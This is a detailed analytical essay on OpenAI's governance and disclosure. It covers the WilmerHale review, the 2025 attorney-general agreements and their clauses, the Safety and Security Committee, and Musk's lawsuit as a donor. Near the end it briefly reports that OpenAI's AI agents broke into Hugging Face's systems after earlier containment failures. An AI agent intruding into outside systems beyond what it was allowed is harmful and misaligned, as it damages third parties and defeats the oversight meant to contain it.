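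Fairness to the accused deserves more weight than OpenAI's critics tend to give it. The old board fired Altman without letting him answer its concerns, and publishing untested allegations would have repeated that unfairness more publicly. An investigating firm can address this problem by showing its draft findings to the people it criticises and printing their replies. Secrecy can also be unfair. OpenAI published a summary that included WilmerHale's criticism of the former directors' conduct but left out the evidence that might have explained their hurry. On the day of the announcement, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The summary does not mention these complaints.

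The stability argument against publication is that staff, customers and investors might have left if a damaging report had appeared while OpenAI was rebuilding its board. The fear was reasonable after November 2023, when the old board had failed to foresee how firing Altman would destabilise the company. But the old board's silence seems to have made things worse for it. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that the directors had not been very transparent, and that Altman was able to tell investors they had fired him over something vague. The new board kept the company together but left unresolved a dispute about Altman's honesty, and revelations about it were still emerging two years later.

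OpenAI could have taken a middle course and published the findings without the evidence. WilmerHale could have listed the main allegations and said whether it found each one true, false or unproven, while keeping the witnesses' names and documents private. Readers would then have known the firm's conclusions, though they would have had to take them on trust. Baylor's experience shows that this could have led to a partial waiver of privilege. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the public's confidence was worth that risk, and a charity has more reason than an ordinary company to think so, since the public is its beneficiary.

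### What happened when others published

Farrow contrasts WilmerHale's review of OpenAI with the investigations of the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. A predecessor of the firm worked on both investigations. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Enron and WorldCom were bankrupt when the reports appeared in 2002 and 2003, so publication could no longer scare off investors. Organisations that had to keep operating are a better comparison.

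In April 2017 the independent directors of Wells Fargo, a US bank, published a report of about 110 pages on how employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The report was based on 100 interviews and a search of 35 million documents. The directors named the executives they held responsible and took back another $75 million in pay from two of them. Shareholders could use the report against the board itself, and some directors only narrowly won re-election that month. Because the report was public, critics could also argue that the directors had been too gentle about their own role.

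Pennsylvania State University, which is tax-exempt and receives state money, went further by letting an outside investigator publish his report without its trustees reviewing it first. The trustees hired Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, after prosecutors charged Jerry Sandusky, a former assistant football coach, with sexually abusing children. Freeh's 267-page report, published in July 2012, accused the university's president, two other administrators and the head coach, Joe Paterno, of concealing what they knew about the abuse.

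Publishing the report did serious damage. Within two weeks, the body that governs college sports had relied on it, without investigating for itself, to fine the university $60 million and ban its football team from post-season games for four years. Paterno had died before Freeh could interview him, and his family commissioned a rebuttal. Some trustees elected by alumni later sued for access to Freeh's source material and concluded that it did not support his main findings. But a jury convicted the former president of endangering children, and the two administrators pleaded guilty to the same offence. Penn State's case supports the argument that it is unfair to publish strong conclusions about people who haven't answered them. It also shows why the evidence matters, since the trustees could not assess Freeh's conclusions until they had seen it.

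In the Oxfam case, a regulator published the findings. Oxfam GB, a British aid charity, had investigated staff in Haiti in 2011 for sexual misconduct, including paying for sex. It announced that there had been misconduct but did not tell the public that it was sexual, which The Times revealed in February 2018. About 7,000 regular donors cancelled their gifts within ten days, and Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for new British government money. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has a statutory power to publish the results of its inquiries. In June 2019 it published its report on Oxfam, criticised the charity for failing to be full and frank in 2011, and issued an official warning.

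Oxfam suffered most of its losses before the Commission published anything, because people discovered that the charity had told the public too little. The short statement of 2011 delayed the damage for seven years and then probably increased it. OpenAI has suffered nothing comparable. Its customers and investors stayed, and it does not depend on small donors who can leave within a week. A charity funded by a business therefore faces much less of the financial pressure that Oxfam faced, and no US regulator made up for this by publishing an account of the 2023 crisis.

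### The reforms announced with the summary

OpenAI announced changes to its governance on the same day. Altman rejoined the board, which OpenAI had committed to expanding. The new members were Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The board adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and added committees, including one on mission and strategy.

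These were sensible responses to the problems of a board that had been small and had struggled to get reliable information. But the announcement describes each policy in a single line and does not include the text. Three months earlier, OpenAI had declined to give WIRED its existing conflict-of-interest policy, so the public had no old version to compare with the new one, which OpenAI claimed was stronger. In October 2024, OpenAI did publish a policy on how employees can raise concerns, after some had complained publicly about restrictive exit agreements.

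The conflict policy and the work of the reported audit committee remained private. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee was still asking for both. In its letter, the House committee connected them with one of the problems that preceded the crisis: directors who did not know about Altman's investments could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

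## The attorneys general and the 2025 agreements with OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can order OpenAI to produce the conflict-of-interest policy it refused to give WIRED. In October 2025, OpenAI also made ongoing promises to keep them informed about its governance, and in exchange they agreed not to oppose its recapitalization. Only two of those promises require OpenAI to publish anything.

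### What each attorney general can demand

California's attorney general supervises charities under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. The Act covers charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and the OpenAI Foundation, which is incorporated in Delaware, does both. Charities covered by the Act must register with the attorney general and report every year. The attorney general can investigate whether a charity is keeping to its purpose, and can order its directors, staff or anyone else with relevant information to testify under oath and produce documents. He does not have to sue first or prove wrongdoing.

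The attorney general usually has ten years from the breach to sue. A court can order an accounting, which is a full statement of what the charity received and where it went. It can also block a transaction, remove directors, or order directors to restore what the charity lost through their misconduct (restitution). Any money recovered goes back to charitable purposes, not to whoever complained.

Removing directors is harder when the charity is incorporated in another state. Courts normally decide disputes about directors' duties under the law of the state of incorporation, a principle known as the internal affairs doctrine. A California court would therefore probably apply Delaware law to OpenAI's directors, and might leave any decision to remove them to a Delaware court.

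Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, draws her authority over charities mainly from common law, the law judges have developed case by case. Under it, the English Crown protected charities, a role state attorneys general later inherited. Delaware does not require charities to register with her office or send it accounts, so she receives less routine information than California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. But she can subpoena documents and witnesses, and she can sue in the Court of Chancery, which decides most disputes about how Delaware corporations are run.

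In 1984, Delaware's Court of Chancery appointed a new board for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware charity that owned the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft. Howard Hughes, the institute's sole trustee, had died in 1976 leaving no clear successor, and Delaware's attorney general had gone to court. The new board sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors in 1985 for about $5 billion.

Delaware courts are less willing to second-guess a functioning board. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should assess the directors of a charitable corporation by the standards of corporate law, which are less strict than those for trustees. Under these standards, courts give considerable deference to directors who act in good faith, on reasonable information and without a personal stake. To challenge a safety decision by OpenAI's directors, Jennings would need evidence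 of how they reached it, so her power to enforce their duties depends on what information she can get.

### The review of 2024 and 2025

Bonta's office investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). That means the investigation began in spring 2024, some months before Jennings opened her own review. In December 2024 one of Bonta's deputies, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI citing the clauses in its articles of incorporation that irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises to Serve*.

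The same month, OpenAI published its plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business while the non-profit hired staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports that the non-profit would have received a stake worth about $30 billion. The non-profit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder.

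Two coalitions petitioned the attorneys general in April 2025. Not for Private Gain asked both offices to keep the non-profit in control and to demand that OpenAI explain how giving up control would advance the charity's purpose, and why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. EyesOnOpenAI, a group of more than 50 Californian labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, petitioned Bonta alone. According to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta to Protect Up* (2025), the coalition wanted him to halt the conversion until OpenAI's charitable assets, which it valued at up to $300 billion, were back in non-profit hands.

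Neither coalition had a right to a reply, but OpenAI answered the EyesOnOpenAI petition on 15 May, ten days after announcing that the non-profit would keep control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" and likened their arguments to those of Musk and other competitors. It also promised that the non-profit would choose the new company's directors and have a right to consent to any sale or change of mission.

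The letter also contained governance information that OpenAI had no duty to publish. OpenAI wrote that when the non-profit transferred assets to the for-profit arm in 2019, it received a capped stake worth their fair market value, according to an independent valuation requested by its board. It also said that Microsoft's board observer had stayed out of any part of a meeting that could create a conflict, and had given up the seat in July 2024. OpenAI partly answered the open letter's question about the safeguards by saying that many potential investors had declined to invest because its structure did not offer them ordinary shares. But OpenAI chose these facts for its own defence, and outsiders could not check most of them. Its account of the 2019 transfer, for example, omits the price and the valuer's name.

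OpenAI also avoided a dispute over jurisdiction but remained free to raise the issue later. It wrote that questions about the reach of Bonta's authority and the internal affairs doctrine were "not profitably addressed" while it was cooperating with both offices.

While the reviews were still open, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Midas Project's founder said OpenAI had demanded all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were part of its litigation with Musk, whom Encode had supported, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. OpenAI could compel the groups to produce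 documents because it was a party to a lawsuit, but the groups had no lawsuit of their own through which to compel OpenAI to do the same.

In March 2025 California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported that the bill did not mention OpenAI but would have barred non-profits like it from converting into a business or selling more than $100 million of their assets. Within two weeks Papan had replaced the whole text with provisions on aircraft liens, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). After that, the outcome for OpenAI depended on what the two attorneys general could negotiate.

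OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025 and signed the agreement on 27 October. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced her decision the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice reported that it had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Outsiders can't repeat that analysis or judge whether a $130 billion stake and the warrant were a fair price for what the charity gave up because, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI has not disclosed its old profit caps or how many shares the Foundation's warrant could bring.

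### What OpenAI must disclose, and to whom

The California agreement is a contract of 28 clauses, which Bonta's office published in full as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The clauses that require disclosure are these:

| What OpenAI must provide | Clause | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Charter | 4 | The public | Not specified |
| A report on progress toward the mission | 17 | The public | At least yearly |
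| The contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, and any material amendments | 9 | Attorney general | "Promptly" |
| Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | 11 | Attorney general | In advance, with no number of days |
| Meetings with members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee | 18 | Attorney general | Twice a year |
| Meetings with OpenAI Group's senior executives | 18 | Attorney general | Quarterly, or more often as needed |
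| Notice of a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in the Foundation's special share rights or a move of headquarters out of California | 19, 20 | Attorney general | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents |

Clause 4 added little, because the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, was already on its website. The clause also may not prevent OpenAI from changing the Charter. It refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address that OpenAI controls, and the 21 days' notice is required only for changes to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could argue that it may rewrite that promise without telling anyone in advance. Bonta could reply that he had bargained for the text as it stood in October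 2025.

The contract in clause 9 matters more, because it gives the Safety and Security Committee an effective right to approve or block OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's powers also rest on a written resolution that the Foundation's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The agreement quotes one phrase from the resolution, but OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, so the public does not know which decisions OpenAI counts as safety decisions. The distinction is important because OpenAI Group's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests only when they make such decisions.

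Under clause 18, directors and executives must be "available to meet" Bonta's staff, and OpenAI must supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The clause does not list any documents or require anyone to keep minutes, so how much Bonta learns will depend on what his staff ask.

Clauses 19 and 20 are stricter. A notice must include every material fact, and an incomplete one does not start the 21-day period. Bonta can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. These powers give him more time, but no clause lets him refuse the change, even though clause 20 mentions him "making the determination". He would have to persuade a court to stop it.

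OpenAI can keep other governance information to itself unless Bonta asks for it. For example, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or amend its governance guidelines, but OpenAI must notify Bonta of a sale only if it amounts to a change of control, and need not notify him of changes to the guidelines. OpenAI Group's board decides which of its own directors count as independent and does not have to explain why. The agreement also calls for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not require OpenAI to publish them or send them to Bonta.

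Bonta could demand any of these documents under the Supervision Act, but he might not know that there is anything to ask for. The agreement helps by requiring OpenAI to notify him of a few important changes, usually before they take effect.

### Delaware's statement

Jennings's Statement of No Objection contains almost the same conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents and found Delaware counterparts to the public report, the regular meetings and the 21 days' notice. Only California obtained promises about the location of OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets.

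California's agreement is a contract signed by both sides, whereas Delaware's is a declaration that its attorney general will not object if OpenAI meets her conditions. Both offices reserved the right to go to court over a dispute, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bonta could sue over a broken promise. Jennings would more naturally argue that OpenAI had lost the benefit of her decision not to object, or that its directors had breached their duties to the charity. She has less of a contract to rely on but is in a stronger position on the directors' duties, since Delaware law governs them.

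A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, signed the California contract on the charity's behalf. A subsidiary's lawyer can lawfully sign for its parent, but this is a little awkward here because the company's lawyer was committing the charity to supervise the company.

### Who would learn of three changes

Suppose OpenAI wants to move its headquarters to Texas and sends Bonta a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, 4 December 2026. The agreement treats a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. as filed on the next business day, Monday 7 December, so the Foundation could not consent before 28 December. Bonta would have three weeks to question OpenAI, hire experts and decide whether to sue. He could also cite clause 1, in which OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, though the directors' duties and the mission take precedence over that promise. Delaware's statement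 has no equivalent notice requirement for a move, and OpenAI could choose when to tell the public.

Suppose the Foundation's board reduces the authority of the Safety and Security Committee. If it abolished the committee's power to halt a release, it would break clause 11 outright. It might instead exempt models that OpenAI uses only internally from the committee's review. Clause 11 would require OpenAI to notify Bonta in advance if that change was material, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it was. Because the clause sets no number of days, an email the evening before might be enough. If OpenAI also amended the contract under clause 9, Bonta would receive the new text promptly afterwards. Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, and would have a strong argument that this was one. The public might never find out unless OpenAI announced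 the change or described it in the mission report.

A third possibility is that the Foundation appoints a new director who also joins OpenAI Group's board. No clause of the California agreement, including the one on notice, requires OpenAI to tell anyone about such an appointment. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon, to both boards. The Wall Street Journal reported the appointments first, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, and OpenAI also announced them itself. If OpenAI had said nothing, Bonta's staff might have heard at a quarterly meeting. The Foundation's Form 990 for 2026, which must list its directors, is not due until May 2027, or November with an extension.

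The agreement therefore gives Bonta 21 days to consider a change of address, but doesn't require OpenAI to warn him of an appointment that makes the Foundation's board less independent of the company it supervises. Companies add directors often, so a 21-day wait for each one would be a nuisance, but a duty to tell both attorneys general within a few days would have been very little burden on OpenAI.

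### Enforcing the agreement

If OpenAI breaks a term, Bonta can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted in clause 24. The agreement sets no penalty, so he would have to ask the judge to order compliance. Such an order can make OpenAI hand over a missing document, but it is a poor remedy if OpenAI failed to give warning of a change that has already happened. Bonta also keeps his powers under the Supervision Act, because clause 28 reserves all his rights. Court filings are generally public, so a lawsuit would make some information public whatever the judge decided, and OpenAI may fear that more than the order.

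The agreement depends heavily on OpenAI's honesty. Bonta based his decision on information from OpenAI, and under clause 22 his promise not to object holds only if OpenAI omitted no material fact. If it did omit one, he could challenge the recapitalization. But the transaction closed in October 2025, and investors and employees have since relied on the new structure, so a judge would probably hesitate to undo it. The judge might be more willing to order a smaller correction, such as giving the Foundation more shares.

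In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Its members believed that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from him (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). They questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives. They asked for an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of whether the Foundation was independent enough to protect those assets.

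Bonta's office had been investigating OpenAI since 2024, so he may have known about the messages before the public did. To show that OpenAI hid something from him, critics would need to know what it had told him, and the file is not public. Someone could request it under California's public records law, but that law lets the attorney general withhold investigative records. In practice, only Bonta can judge whether OpenAI met the condition in clause 22.

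The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to release the company. The two sides could end or amend the agreement without a hearing, and no clause requires them to announce that they have done so.

Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement. Clause 23 confines its terms to the two parties, and courts seldom let outsiders sue over a government contract unless it was clearly meant to give them that right. A California ballot initiative proposed in 2025 would have given such agreements the force of law, created a board of experts to oversee charities' compliance with their missions, and set up an open process for deciding what the commitments require in practice. The initiative does not appear to have become law.

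Bonta has not yet tested the agreement in court, as far as press reports show. When he sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* (2026).

### The first year

In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's record on 20 commitments. It could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five, presumed it was keeping another eight because it found no sign otherwise, and rated the remaining seven as partly met, doubtful or too early to judge. These campaigners want tighter oversight, so their doubts are not neutral, but the eight presumptions give a fair idea of how little outsiders can see. Those eight commitments cover the meetings with the attorneys general, the safety committee's contract, and the yearly training on directors'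 duties to each board.

Even one of the five confirmed commitments became visible only through Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said there had been no pushback. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called non-profit control "illusory" because there was no evidence of the non-profit ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is the best public answer to that criticism, though Altman's dismissal in 2023 is arguably another counterexample. The public still lacks details of when and why the committee stepped in, and OpenAI has no specific duty to publish them.

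The overlap between the boards has barely changed. Clause 14 gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, serving only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appears to come from EyesOnOpenAI, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. By its count, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Before the three appointments of 2026, apparently seven of eight did, so the proportion has fallen slightly.

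On one reading of California's wording, Christiano's appointment did not satisfy it. Clause 14 requires that "at least one current NFP director" serve only on the non-profit's board. If "current" refers to the directors of October 2025, one of them had to leave OpenAI Group's board, and a new director does not count. If it means anyone who is a director at the deadline, Christiano counts. Delaware's condition, as Jennings's office summarised it, requires only two directors who are not on the company's board, and his appointment clearly meets that. The critics accept in their report card that he satisfied the California agreement too, so a dispute over the word seems unlikely. The stricter reading would have reduced the number of directors who sit on both boards, whereas OpenAI's approach only reduced their share of the non-profit's board.

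Christiano's background makes his appointment more important than it would appear from the numbers alone. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would serve on the Safety and Security Committee. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI would need to publish more about the committee.

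The complaint about staffing is harder to settle. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the campaigners could not tell whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain such agents. The agreement does not go as far as the *OpenAI Report Card*, which treats proper staffing of the committee as a requirement. Clause 13 entitles the Foundation to whatever staff and resources it reasonably requires from OpenAI Group, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Any shortage is therefore largely the Foundation's own choice, though most of its board members are also directors of OpenAI Group.

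In March 2026 OpenAI named a chief financial officer for the Foundation and leaders for its AI safety and life sciences programmes, and the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. These people mainly run finances and grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's trial that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony accurately describes who does the daily work, but it leaves out the supervision that both attorneys general had assigned to the non-profit.

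Outsiders also struggle to check the promises about independent directors. The campaigners found no public confirmation of whether OpenAI Group had set up the three committees that clause 16 requires, or who sat on them, although press reports in July had named Vince as chair of the audit committee. They also noted that Vince and Vélez run companies that are OpenAI customers. Those ties do not settle whether either man is independent, because the agreement leaves that decision to OpenAI Group's board, which has not published its reasoning.

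OpenAI has responded to criticism of its first year by saying that it is cooperating. After Bonta sued, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published on the Hugging Face attack. The public cannot check the claim of cooperation, because neither side has disclosed when they met or what they discussed. Bonta's office went beyond the meetings that autumn and served the investigative subpoena to ask what the California Department of Justice called "additional questions" about OpenAI's security incidents. Either the regular meetings had not answered those questions, or Bonta wanted answers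 that OpenAI was legally bound to give.

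## Elon Musk's lawsuit as a donor

Members of the public cannot enforce OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. Elon Musk argued that he was in a stronger position than the public because he had given OpenAI about $38 million, more than a quarter of what its early donors contributed. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, decided that he had sued too late. By then his lawyers had obtained internal emails, contracts and sworn testimony about OpenAI's governance, including the 2023 crisis, much of it new to the public.

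### Why a donor usually cannot sue

Donors in the United States generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose. They no longer own the money they gave, and the law treats the public as the injured party. Courts also worry that donors and their heirs would harass charities with lawsuits, so they leave enforcement to the attorney general. Connecticut's Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had paid for scholarships in medical subjects, and the university then closed its nursing school. The court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved the right to do so.

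There are several exceptions:

- A donor can make the gift under a contract or restrict it to a particular use. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart surgery that UCLA had allegedly failed to fill with a qualified person.
- A donor can keep an interest in the property, for example through a clause that returns land to the family if it stops being used as a hospital.
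- People with a "special interest" in a charity can sometimes sue, if they are a small group with a definite stake. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the District of Columbia's highest court let elderly women who were eligible to live in a charitable home challenge plans to close it. Humanity, OpenAI's beneficiary, is too large a group to qualify.
- In some states, a current director can sue the rest of the board.
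- The attorney general can authorise a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. The relator pays for the case, but the attorney general controls it and can end it.

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, including the charity, its members, officers and directors, anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and relators (people the attorney general authorizes to sue). It does not mention donors as such. In the leading case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), which predates the section, the state's Supreme Court allowed a minority of the college's trustees to sue to stop it from abandoning osteopathy for conventional medicine. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who sues and then loses her seat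 can continue the case.

Delaware is stricter about who can sue. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Court of Chancery said that only the attorney general can enforce a charitable trust. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a director of a business corporation sue on the company's behalf. If the same rule applies to charities, the directors who dismissed Altman could not have sued on the nonprofit's behalf in a Delaware court over a dispute with their colleagues. They might have been able to do so in California if they had sued before leaving the board.

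None of these exceptions gives a donor a general right to information. A donor can negotiate for reports or audits as a condition of the gift, and a director can inspect the charity's records, but a relator does not get the attorney general's power to demand documents before suing. A donor without a contract therefore has to describe misconduct convincingly enough to survive a motion to dismiss, usually before seeing the documents that might prove it.

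### The complaints and the preliminary injunction

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew the case in June, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. By November the suit had 26 claims and two more plaintiffs, his AI company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) records that Musk and Zilis also tried to sue on OpenAI's behalf. But Musk had left the board in 2018 and Zilis in March 2023, so neither could rely on being a current director. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that any standing Musk had must come from an interest in OpenAI's assets.

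The plaintiffs asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to join as a plaintiff, and when he did not answer, they listed him as a defendant. His office declined to join in 2025, saying Musk had not shown how his case served the public interest. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had told the judge in a brief that she was reviewing OpenAI's plans, but did not take Musk's side either. Both attorneys general instead negotiated with OpenAI themselves. Musk later asked the court to undo the recapitalization they had agreed not to oppose.

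Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting into a for-profit enterprise or transferring important assets while the case was pending. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She wrote that emails in which Altman and Greg Brockman reassured Musk about their motives were "highly suggestive", but that other evidence implied Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She called it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

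In her refusal, the judge still warned OpenAI that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" towards the plaintiffs, and she offered an early trial on the main claims. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a non-profit's choice to convert. Two months after the ruling, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the non-profit's control. It credited the attorneys general, and it isn't clear whether the judge's warning also influenced the decision.

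### How Musk obtained standing

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to reject Musk's main claims without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). She refused on 15 January 2026, in a ruling that is unusually favourable to donors. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* shows that she relied on the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of US law written by legal scholars, judges and practising lawyers. Under the second edition (1959), a person who created a charitable trust had no right to enforce it on that basis alone, but the third edition (2012) gives them that right. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted this change, and the judge replied that the state's courts already use the third edition for guidance.

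OpenAI also argued that the internal affairs doctrine, which it had not used in its reply to EyesOnOpenAI, exempted it from section 5142 because it was a Delaware corporation. The judge rejected the argument because OpenAI held its charitable assets, did most of its work and had allegedly broken its duties in California. Her decision concerned who could sue, so another court might still apply Delaware law to the directors' duties. But the decision would help a California attorney general who faced the same objection.

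A third dispute arose because much of Musk's money passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that give the donor an immediate tax deduction. The sponsor owns the money and usually follows the donor's advice about where to send it, but does not have to. OpenAI said Musk had given up any legal interest when he paid into the funds. The judge disagreed, because Musk had advised the sponsors to support OpenAI and they had done so. Many wealthy Americans give this way, and the opposite ruling would have prevented many of them from suing.

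That left the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is given for a specific purpose rather than for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and stay a non-profit. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial.

The judge's view of donors' rights may not last. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and OpenAI had a reasonable argument that California's legislature chose to leave donors out of section 5142. The donor in *L.B. Research* also had written terms that moved the money to another medical school if UCLA broke them, while Musk had emails and conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a statement in which OpenAI called his lawsuit "baseless" and part of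 a pattern of harassment.

### The verdict

The judge had already set aside the claims about competition and advertising for later. Shortly before the trial, she separated liability from remedies and limited the jury to an advisory role (Daily Journal, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, 2026). Musk wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the restructuring reversed (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026).

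On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. The claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly at someone else's expense). Following the instructions on the verdict form, the jurors stopped there and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

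International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known of the alleged wrong before its cut-off date. The dates match time limits of three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, counted back from August 2024, and three years for the Microsoft claim, which Musk added in November 2024. OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in 2018. Musk replied that the public disclosures were "bare bones" and hid how much of the charity had moved to the business, and that he therefore understood the situation only in 2023.

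A charity's disclosures can start the time limit for a donor to sue without giving the donor enough evidence to prove a case. The jury did not explain its reasoning, and Musk was unusually well informed for a donor, since Zilis passed him news of OpenAI after he left. An ordinary donor could more plausibly claim to have known nothing. California's attorney general has longer, usually ten years, so he would have until 2029 to sue over the 2019 transfer unless his own agreement with OpenAI prevents it.

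Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict in court and, on 20 May, in a written order. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal and called the outcome a dispute about "WHEN" the charity was stolen. He could not appeal immediately because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished, so on 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the part he had lost. By August she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the court's docket. xAI has also filed an appeal against OpenAI, but in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

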